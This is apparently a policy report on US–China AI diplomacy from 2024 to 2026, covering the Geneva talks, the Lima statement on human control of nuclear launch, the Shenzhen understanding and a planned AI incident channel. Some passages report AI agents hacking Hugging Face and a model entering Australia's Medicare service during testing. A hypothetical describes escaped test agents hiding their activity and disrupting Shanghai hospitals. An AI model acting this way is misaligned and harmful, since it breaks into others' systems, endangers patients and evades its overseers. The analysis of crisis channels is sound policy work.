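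China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, a multinational statement on AI risks, in November 2023, so Beijing probably did not reject the whole subject. Its delegates may well have rejected the American emphasis on extreme scenarios. Apart from the official readout, none of these Chinese accounts comes from someone identified as a delegate, so they cannot establish what the Chinese delegates said at the talks.

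### Disagreement over military AI

Sources also disagree about how much of the meeting concerned military AI. MacCarthy and Schonander write that it "focused on AI military applications". On the press call, officials said they expected to discuss AI's role in military and national security matters. Asked whether nuclear weapons would have priority, an official said only that the talks would cover the full range of risks. The readouts do not mention military uses, and the account by four attendees in the *Los Angeles Times* is about runaway AI and export controls.

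Nuclear weapons probably came up. The Japan Times reported that officials from both sides stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer. The Washington Times (2024) reported that, during the Geneva talks, Beijing had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces. It based its story on Chhabra's appearance at the Council on Foreign Relations. According to the transcript, Nakashima asked whether AI in nuclear command and control had come up in Geneva. Chhabra restated the American position that autonomous systems should stay away from launch decisions and said that China had not agreed to this "to date", but he did not say that China had refused in Geneva.

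The evidence therefore supports the claim that the two sides discussed military risks to some extent, but not the claim that these were the main subject. Neither defense ministry attended, which also counts against the second claim, since a detailed exchange on doctrine or weapons testing would have needed them.

### More than two years without official talks

After the meeting, Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the talks should be judged by whether they continued, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. The two governments agreed to a second round, but it had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

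*Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary published by the Singapore research institute RSIS a week after Geneva, warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the dialogue. Sullivan says that he urged Trump's incoming team to continue it and that they did not seem particularly interested. However, Trump's return cannot explain the whole gap in talks, because the Biden administration had eight months after Geneva to meet again.

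In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, the Chinese foreign ministry announced (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On September 3, Xiao said the two governments had still not held an official conversation on AI in more than two years. Officials discussed AI again later that month, in the talks that led to the incident channel.

On the five-level scale, official dialogue had reached "agreed" by April 2024. It did not rise to "working" after the Geneva meeting, because the two governments neither set a schedule nor created a standing group of officials, and a regular dialogue needs at least one of these. The rating fell to "not taken up" in 2025, when the new administration let the plan lapse, and returned to "agreed" in May 2026. The crisis hotline stayed at "not taken up" throughout the Biden administration. Chhabra hoped the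 dialogue itself would remain a channel the two sides could use when needed, but it had no known arrangements for urgent messages.

### Whether the mismatch caused the failure

MacCarthy and Schonander blame the choice of delegates for the drift into politics and trade, while Ryan Hass, a former US official, blames poor preparation. In the Brookings Institution podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the talks "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the likely results. The conflicting announcements of May 13 and the short time between Blinken's visit and the meeting support his account.

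A second round could have included more Chinese AI specialists if the delegates were the problem, or an agenda settled in advance if that was the problem. Neither change would have removed the dispute over chips. Beijing may have put diplomats in charge because it wanted to discuss American restrictions, in which case the mismatch between the delegations was as much a result of the disagreement as a cause of it. Chinese engineers would have represented the same government and probably raised the same complaint. Better preparation could have moved that complaint to another forum, but only if Beijing was willing to discuss safety without any movement on chips. The two governments held no second round in 2024 that could have tested this.

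### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The best argument that the meeting mattered is that it may have led to a later agreement between Biden and Xi. In Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's newsletter says the Geneva dialogue "produced" this agreement.

Some evidence supports a connection. Officials had apparently discussed the danger in Geneva, and the RSIS commentary suggested human control of nuclear weapons as the next topic. In June, US Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell said that China was reluctant to discuss limits on its growing arsenal but might talk about other nuclear issues. The Washington Times reported that he included AI among those issues.

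But the American request predated the dialogue. The United States had committed to human control in 2022, and earlier in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China to do the same. China had still not agreed a month after Geneva, and the two sides held no second round before their leaders met in Peru. China's change of position, or its willingness to state one, therefore came at least partly through other channels.

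MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already favored human control for its own reasons and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If so, the statement depended more on a leaders' summit than on a meeting of experts. Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal", the first proof that the two countries could do something together on AI, which suggests he did not think the Geneva talks had proved this.

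The Geneva meeting may have helped by giving officials a chance to explain the request in person. Showing that it did more would require someone involved in the negotiations to trace China's decision back to the meeting, which the public accounts by Sullivan and Chhabra do not do.

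## The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear launch decisions, November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, six months after the Geneva talks and two months before Biden left office. They agreed that humans should stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is item 9 of the twelve measures. The two countries had never made such a statement together. They signed no document, and the agreement consists of one sentence in each government's readout of the meeting.

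### The wording of the two readouts

The American text is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese text is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English version, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). The table compares the points on AI and nuclear weapons that each government attributed to both leaders.

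| Subject | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Military AI in general | Consider the risks carefully and develop the technology prudently and responsibly | No mention |
| AI risks and safety | Address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety | No mention |
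| Cooperation | Improve international cooperation and promote "AI for good for all" | Enhance international cooperation and promote "AI for good for all" |

The American and Chinese sentences on nuclear launch decisions are nearly identical. The two governments' summaries of the Geneva talks had little in common, so the match suggests that officials agreed on the wording beforehand. A reporter in Lima told Jake Sullivan that the two sides had obviously negotiated it in advance, and Sullivan did not dispute this, according to the White House transcript, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

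The two readouts match less closely on other points. Only the American one includes a call by both leaders for prudence in military AI, so a claim that Xi agreed to this in Lima depends on that readout alone.

Both nuclear sentences directly follow passages on AI, though neither mentions it. Sullivan told reporters that the statement concerned the intersection of AI and nuclear doctrine. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* calls the American sentence the one notable development in a readout that otherwise largely mirrored the previous year's, and links its importance to Russian saber-rattling.

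### What the sentence covers

Before a leader decides whether to launch, satellites and radars detect a possible attack, officers and software judge whether it is real, and staff prepare options and targets. The Lima sentence covers the leader's decision, so a government could hand much of the earlier work to AI without contradicting it.

A false alarm in 1983 shows why the work done before a launch decision matters. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false and told his superiors so. He had no authority to launch missiles. If software had done his job and passed the warning on as genuine, Soviet leaders would still have decided whether to launch, but with wrong information and only minutes to check it.

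The Lima sentence also leaves unclear whether "control" requires a human to decide at the time of launch. Horowitz and Scharre wanted their proposed agreement to rule out a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically. A leader who switched on such a system in peacetime could argue that a human had already made the decision.

The readouts provide for no verification, and probably could not have, since launch procedures are among the best-kept secrets of any nuclear power. Sullivan described the statement as a basic principle to build on. He classed the Lima statement as nuclear risk reduction, which covers practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which deals with how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them. His description of nuclear risk reduction is close to the definition of a CBM.

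### Earlier commitments and China's reluctance

Horowitz and Scharre had already included the idea of a joint pledge in their January 2021 catalog. Two months later, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

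The United States made its own commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out its nuclear policy. That year it also joined Britain and France in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states forgo nuclear weapons and five recognized nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The three governments promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. This goes further than the Lima sentence because it also covers actions that inform a decision, such as providing warning data and analyzing intelligence.

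China made no equivalent promise. Before the Woodside summit of November 2023, the *South China Morning Post* reported that Biden and Xi would pledge to limit AI in the control of nuclear warheads, but their public statements contained no such pledge. Washington also had trouble getting Beijing to discuss nuclear weapons in general. *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*, a *Guardian* report on the Lima meeting, says the two governments briefly resumed official nuclear talks in November 2023 but they then stalled, although semi-official exchanges had also resumed. China suspended the official talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

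In September 2024, China also declined to endorse the outcome document of the REAIM summit in Seoul. That document included many principles for military AI, and one repeated the broad 2022 wording on human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions.

### Possible reasons for the change

Two months after Seoul, Xi accepted a version of the principle. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether and how China's position had changed, he replied that he could not speak for Chinese decision-making. The reporter pressed him, and he said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

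China may have agreed in Lima partly because the wording was narrower. Endorsing the Seoul document would have meant accepting human control over everything critical to a nuclear decision, along with the rest of a long text. The Lima statement covered only the decision itself and placed no restriction on software in China's warning and planning systems.

The setting may also have helped. At Seoul, China would have been one of dozens of signatories, many of them American allies. In Lima, Xi made the statement alongside an American president, and the Chinese foreign ministry's readout lists treating each other as equals among his lessons from the previous four years. He also had reason to want calm relations before a new US administration took office. These explanations fit the known facts, but no Chinese official has publicly confirmed any of them.

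The United States probably made no concession on computer chips. In Lima, Xi complained about "small yard, high fences", meaning American export controls on a limited range of advanced technology. Biden defended the controls, and Sullivan said the administration would urge its successor to keep them. The leaders therefore agreed on a general principle despite the dispute that had dominated the American participants' accounts of Geneva.

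### How much the two governments gave up

Some early coverage treated the statement as a breakthrough. Nover, in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called it a "big victory" for Biden. Sullivan was more careful, seeing it as a foundation for joint work on nuclear risk and AI safety. He did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, but he described a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces".

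On this reading, the Lima statement was the first substantive understanding between the United States and China on AI. Both countries had already signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations in 2024. But many other states supported those texts, which dealt with AI in general terms, while the Lima statement was bilateral and concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons.

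In their July 2026 Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander treat the declaration as less than a formal agreement and emphasize that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's. If the United States had withdrawn its statement the next day, China would have had the same reasons as before to keep humans in control.

Most of the evidence supports the view that the statement changed little. The American policy of keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions dated from 2022, and Sullivan saw no immediate danger for the statement to address. Horowitz and Scharre had predicted that most states would sign such a pledge only if it already matched their practice.

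Their account does not fully explain why China waited. If Beijing already intended to keep humans in control, it could have said so in 2022 with little apparent downside. It may have wanted to keep rivals guessing about its nuclear forces, or to avoid endorsing an American formula. By joining the statement in Lima, it gave up some of its freedom to remain noncommittal, a real but small concession that required no visible change in its forces.

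MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the statement might be a model for the renewed US–China dialogue, in which each government could announce what it is willing to do for its own reasons. Such parallel announcements avoid much of the verification problem, because neither side has to prove its compliance to get something in return. The announcements are also limited to measures that both governments already find acceptable.

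### What a statement of principle can still do

Such a statement can serve as a reference point, as an older sentence about nuclear weapons shows. In January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Russian leaders went on to make nuclear threats. The sentence did not prevent this, but other governments could point out that Russia had endorsed it. Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump reaffirmed the sentence in November 2026.

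The Lima statement could work in a similar way. If a Chinese or American official proposed automatic retaliation, colleagues who opposed it could point out that their president had rejected it, at least on the most natural reading. Negotiators could also try to extend the principle from the launch decision to warning systems. But a government could cite the pledge as proof of its caution while automating nearly everything that leads up to the decision.

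The statement's effect depends largely on whether later leaders adopt it. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would implement the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not," and added that every new administration makes its own decisions.

### The UN vote of 2025 and Russia's position

In 2025 the UN General Assembly considered a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. The resolution went beyond the Lima statement. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on November 6 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

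The full Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations account of the vote, the nine opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that all nuclear weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the opponents, so it must have abstained.

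The United States, Britain and France voted against a text that demanded human control and oversight, three years after promising human control themselves. Their votes do not show that they had abandoned the promise. The UN General Assembly resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), opens by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee against their use. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence may object to that passage while agreeing that humans should decide on a launch. It may also object to other states setting rules for its command systems.

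The nuclear subject seems to have caused much of the disagreement, since on the same day in November the committee approved a broader resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* attributes the nuclear resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. RSIS still considers the resolution a key platform for further talks on human oversight of these systems.

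Russia took no part in the Lima statement, and its 2025 vote did not bring it closer to endorsing the principle of human control over nuclear launch decisions. It had an opportunity to do so on November 19, 2026, when Putin met Xi and Trump in Shenzhen. Their declaration, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but does not mention AI or human control of launch decisions.

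The promised dialogue could take up the Lima principle, but China's attitude toward three-way nuclear talks is uncertain. In the *Global Times* article *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, Shen and Wang (2026) cite an expert who considers trilateral negotiations neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. In its national report on the NPT, released in April 2026, China restated its ultimate goal of prohibiting and destroying all nuclear weapons. The article's quotations from the report concern disarmament and do not mention AI.

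### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

Trump and Xi also met separately in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

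Bessent described the understanding in several ways. He said in one sentence that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. He later said that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved.

A rule for every military decision would cover a drone that selects its own target or an air-defense system that fires faster than a person can react, while a rule for major operations might cover neither. Human involvement is also a weaker standard than human control, the standard in the Lima statement, since an officer who approves a computer's list of targets after a few seconds is involved in the decision but may not control it. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the quoted remarks, but a nuclear strike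 would count as a major military action under any ordinary meaning of the phrase.

The Chinese evidence is weaker after Shenzhen than it was after Lima. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) also relied on an American account, but the Chinese foreign ministry had published a matching sentence by the next morning in Beijing. After Shenzhen, the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called on both countries to guard against AI security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Its account, republished as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong 2026), presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions. It does say that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

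Neither this account nor the three-power declaration confirms what Bessent said. Xi's remark makes an exchange on the subject plausible, but he may have been expressing a general principle that Bessent understood as a military commitment. Shen and Wang report that Trump said on November 20 that the two countries could work together on safeguards for super intelligence, which sounds more like a plan than a completed agreement.

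Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. Earlier that week the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. As in Lima, the dispute over technology evidently did not stop the leaders from discussing human control. On November 28, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how this would work in practice.

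On the five-level scale, human control of nuclear launch has counted as "stated" between the United States and China since November 2024. As of December 5, 2026, the broader Shenzhen understanding did not yet qualify, because its military content was known only from the American account. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and a joint text or matching readouts from that meeting could move the understanding to "stated".

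## The US–China incident channel and dialogue of 2026

In late September 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. This was the closest the two countries came between 2023 and 2026 to the first two of the twelve measures, crisis hotlines and incident sharing. Each government announced the plans in only a few sentences, without specifying how the channel would work.

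### From the Mythos announcement to the Beijing summit

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced the AI model Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organizations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by two IAPS researchers, reports that the limited release appears to have changed the Trump administration's approach to the most capable models. An executive order then strengthened government oversight of such models. The researchers add that Mythos caused significant concern among their Chinese counterparts.

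China had already begun to plan for AI emergencies. Its 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and Xi had recently singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. The IAPS researchers think this similarity in outlook makes a channel easier to negotiate. If both governments expect to benefit about equally, neither can easily demand a concession for taking part. By American accounts, the Geneva talks of 2024 lacked this balance.

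After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would start discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors, probably within four to eight weeks. Trump mentioned "guardrails". But the leaders did not formalize the dialogue at the time, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Officials held their first talks about four months later.

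### The Hugging Face hack and the New York talks

In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. Lim and Kok call such cybersecurity incidents unprecedented and write that the incidents made calls for independent safety evaluations and common global standards more urgent.

The hack illustrates the need for a warning channel better than Mythos does, because the OpenAI agents broke into another organization's systems, whereas Anthropic had chosen to hold back a dangerous capability. Hugging Face has its headquarters in the United States, but if the agents had entered a Chinese company's servers, Washington would have had to explain the intrusion to a rival. Neither government cited Mythos or the hack when announcing the channel, so the evidence that these events led to it is mostly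 their timing.

Relations over AI were poor in the weeks before the talks. On September 8 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for a slowdown for safety reasons, but also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger.

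On September 20 Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters the two countries had established an AI dialogue and might hold the next meeting in about two months. He also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue was part of the eighth round of those consultations, which also covered tariff cuts and planned councils on trade and investment. A Chinese-language report of the same briefing, 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), adds that He and Bessent took part as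 each side's lead official. The ministry's wording does not make clear whether they lead the AI dialogue or only the trade talks. The ministry said follow-up work would go through the trade mechanism.

In Geneva, by contrast, diplomats and national security staff had led the delegations. The trade officials meet often and have direct access to their leaders, which should help keep AI under discussion. But if AI shares an agenda with tariffs and farm purchases, a trade dispute could also stop the AI talks. The IAPS researchers had warned against letting either side use a channel as leverage in broader negotiations.

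### The American and Chinese statements of September 26

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from September 23 to 25. The White House published the results late on the last evening in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), and China's government published its own version on September 26. The table below compares the relevant passages from both, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

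| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
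| Incident channel | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Responsible offices | None named | None named |

Apart from the name of the technology, the passages are almost the same, which suggests that officials negotiated them together. The American wording on timing would also have allowed a meeting in October, while the Chinese wording specified November.

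Trump adopted the term "super intelligence" after complaining on social media about the word "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, but the administration applies its term to AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. But the Chinese passages use "AI" throughout, as did a foreign ministry spokesperson on September 28, in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On September 29, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the "era of super intelligence".

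The different names probably do not change what the channel covers, but they could cause confusion in an emergency. A hurried American message about an "SI incident" might suggest a far more powerful system than the one that had failed.

When asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, the Chinese spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for global governance. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The two governments had agreed to warn each other of incidents without agreeing on how serious the danger was or where states should negotiate rules for it.

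### The memorandum on military crisis communications

China's foreign ministry said the two sides had also agreed at the summit to sign a separate memorandum of understanding on strengthening crisis communications and preventing crises between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make the calmer relationship last.

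The two militaries already had regular meetings to build on. Their Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group met for the fourth time on November 2 and 3 in Washington, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Officers met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 to review how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed on the agenda for their 2027 working group meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). China's defense ministry described both meetings in general terms and did not present AI as a subject.

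This leaves some incidents that don't clearly belong to either arrangement. If an autonomous Chinese naval drone malfunctioned and rammed an American ship, the incident would involve AI, but military officers would naturally handle it. Neither government has said which line such incidents should go through. The IAPS researchers propose keeping AI warnings out of military channels, because military contacts are especially likely to stop during a political dispute. That makes sense for an accident at a commercial laboratory, but it would leave a drone collision to the military line, whose staff may know little about why the software failed.

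### Bessent's speech, Shenzhen and the exchange promised for November

Bessent gave the fullest public American account of the plan on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and added that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. China's public summary did not list these areas of work, according to EconoTimes, so they were American expectations, not yet a joint agenda.

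Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes both as optimistic about relations despite a new dispute over AI chips. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but this concerned armed forces' use of AI and did not specify the details of the incident channel.

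As of December 5, public reports leave it unclear whether the two governments held the exchange promised for November. They had not announced a date by November 17. A week later, the Chinese business outlet Caixin published Gilad Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next"), which still described the exchange as set for that month. Abiri may have been repeating the September announcement, since his main argument was about policy. He called the notification mechanism a good first step but pointed out that it works only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

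The governments may also count the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as the exchange, because Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. But they announced other meetings separately. On November 19 China's commerce ministry disclosed that a new US–China Board of Trade had met by video on November 13, and the country's defense ministry reported the Shanghai talks on the day they ended. An unannounced formal AI session would therefore have been unusual, though not impossible. The next occasion for news is the G20 summit in Miami.

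Because of the channel, crisis hotlines and incident sharing between the United States and China reached "agreed" on the five-level scale, and both were still at that level on December 5. The regular dialogue is harder to rate because it had one confirmed meeting, in New York, and a target month for the next, but no known recurring schedule or standing group of officials. It therefore also stays at "agreed", although a confirmed second meeting would be a good reason to raise it to "working".

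### Published designs for the channel

Two published sources show what the governments would need to settle. One is a set of provisional recommendations by IAPS researchers, published after the Beijing summit but before the United States proposed the channel. The other is a Chinese commentary from the autumn, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), published by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November.

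| Question | Public American and Chinese position | IAPS researchers | Yuyuan Tantian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the channel? | No offices named | Civilian agencies with technical staff | No proposal |
| What triggers a warning? | A "serious" incident, according to Bessent | An event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | Model escape or loss of control, on a jointly defined scale of risk |
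| How quickly? | Promptly, according to Bessent, with no deadline | Faster than diplomatic cables and existing hotlines | Within an agreed time |
| Is reporting voluntary? | No public answer | Yes, with no enforceable commitments | No, with agreed consequences for failing to report |
| What do the two sides share? | No public answer | Technical facts, without intelligence or accusations | An agreed list of information |
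| Do laboratories take part? | No public role | Indirectly, through the US testing agency | No proposal |

The clearest disagreement is over whether reporting should be voluntary. Yuyuan Tantian argues that the arrangement must be more than a verbal promise, because without reports the two countries cannot build a record of cases and learn how risks develop. The IAPS researchers want the channel to impose no obligations, so that joining is a small burden and gives neither side an advantage.

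If reporting is voluntary, a government can stay silent about the incidents that embarrass it most, which may be the ones its rival most needs to understand. Enforcing a binding rule would require showing that a government knew about an incident and failed to report it, which takes the kind of verification that CBMs usually avoid. No court or inspectorate could penalize either country, so a binding rule would probably rely mainly on embarrassment, or on one side suspending its own warnings.

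The September announcement resembles the IAPS proposal, but the idea of a hotline for AI incidents was already familiar. Lawfare, for example, had published an argument for AI crisis communications as part of a layered defense, in which governments need a way to contain incidents that preventive measures fail to stop. The two governments also departed significantly from the IAPS design by having trade officials take the lead in New York.

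### What would count as an incident

Bessent described the trigger in two ways. In September he spoke of AI incidents that could threaten national security. In November, according to EconoTimes, he said either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. The November description depends on where the model came from as well as on the harm.

The difference matters when a model spreads beyond its developer's control. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model for anyone to download, and criminals in a third country use it to attack American hospitals. The incident would threaten American security and involve a Chinese model, but the Chinese government might not know about it until the United States complained. A duty to report incidents with one's "own" models would then be of little use. The protocol on nonstate actors that Bessent mentioned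 in May would be more relevant, but the September statements do not refer to it.

An event from June 2026 shows how hard it is to set a threshold for warnings. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed. If the service had been Chinese, the IAPS definition would probably not have required a warning, since nothing endangered life or property on a scale that called for an urgent response. But Chinese officials who found an American model inside a government health system might well have suspected espionage.

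A threshold based on damage would therefore miss incidents that do little harm but look hostile, which are the ones a CBM should help explain. A lower threshold would catch them but could produce so many notices that officials stopped reading them carefully. One solution would be to require a warning for any unauthorized entry into the other country's government or critical systems, whatever the damage, and to leave other incidents to a routine exchange. The IAPS researchers recommend regular non-emergency contacts and exclude slow problems such as a model's gradual decline in performance.

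They would also leave clearly hostile acts by a government to other channels. That exclusion is easy to apply after an investigation, but in the first hours officials may not know whether they are dealing with an attack. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of the response, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

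### Who would staff it, and what laboratories would do

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* suggests possible hosts for the channel in each country. The U.S. State Department would lead on the American side, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models and is the main federal contact for their developers. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before release. Diplomats in both countries could then consult people who understand the technology.

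The United States already has a precedent in its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the State Department runs. The center's director is a State Department official, and the deputy is a serving senior military officer. The IAPS researchers suggest that a similar center for AI could take its deputy from CAISI. They acknowledge that in China, the Cyberspace Administration might be a better lead agency than the foreign ministry because it would connect the Americans directly with technical experts.

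Bessent and He would be less suitable as first recipients of a message. Their involvement gives the channel political weight, but a treasury secretary and a vice premier cannot be on call at all hours to interpret a server log. They could appoint the technical offices and step in when an incident requires a political decision. The two governments may have privately arranged something like this. Publishing the names of the offices would reveal little of military value and would show outsiders that the channel had reached the "working" level.

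AI companies hold most of the evidence about an incident with a commercial model, including records of what the system did and what its operators asked it to do. Lim and Kok see the absence of these companies from the proposal as a gap. In the IAPS design, CAISI would partly fill it through its existing testing agreements with American developers. But testing agreements cover models before release, and a channel needs companies to report quickly when something goes wrong at any stage, including during an internal test like the one that reached the Australian service.

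### A hypothetical incident

Suppose an American laboratory is testing AI agents on a Friday evening in California. Some of them leave the test environment and break into a cloud company in Shanghai, where it is already Saturday, and several hospitals lose access to their patient records. Nobody in the United States ordered the intrusion, but Chinese security officials can see only that it comes from American servers.

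The first delay would probably occur inside the laboratory, where engineers would have to work out that their own agents were responsible. This could take hours if the agents had hidden their activity. The laboratory would then have to decide whether to tell the US government before being certain. It would have no duty to report under the channel and no designated contact, since the September statements gave laboratories no role.

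An American official would next have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. The danger to hospital patients would make that decision fairly easy under the IAPS definition. It would be harder if the agents had entered only the cloud company's billing system. The official might also worry that a warning would amount to an admission of fault, which China could use to demand compensation or support new accusations against American laboratories.

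If the official decided to send a warning, someone in Beijing would have to be at work on a Saturday to receive it and be able to understand it. Public statements identify no such person. The embassy could pass on a note, but an ordinary diplomat might not know which technical details mattered. The existing line between the two defense ministries would be a poor substitute because calls require 48 hours' notice.

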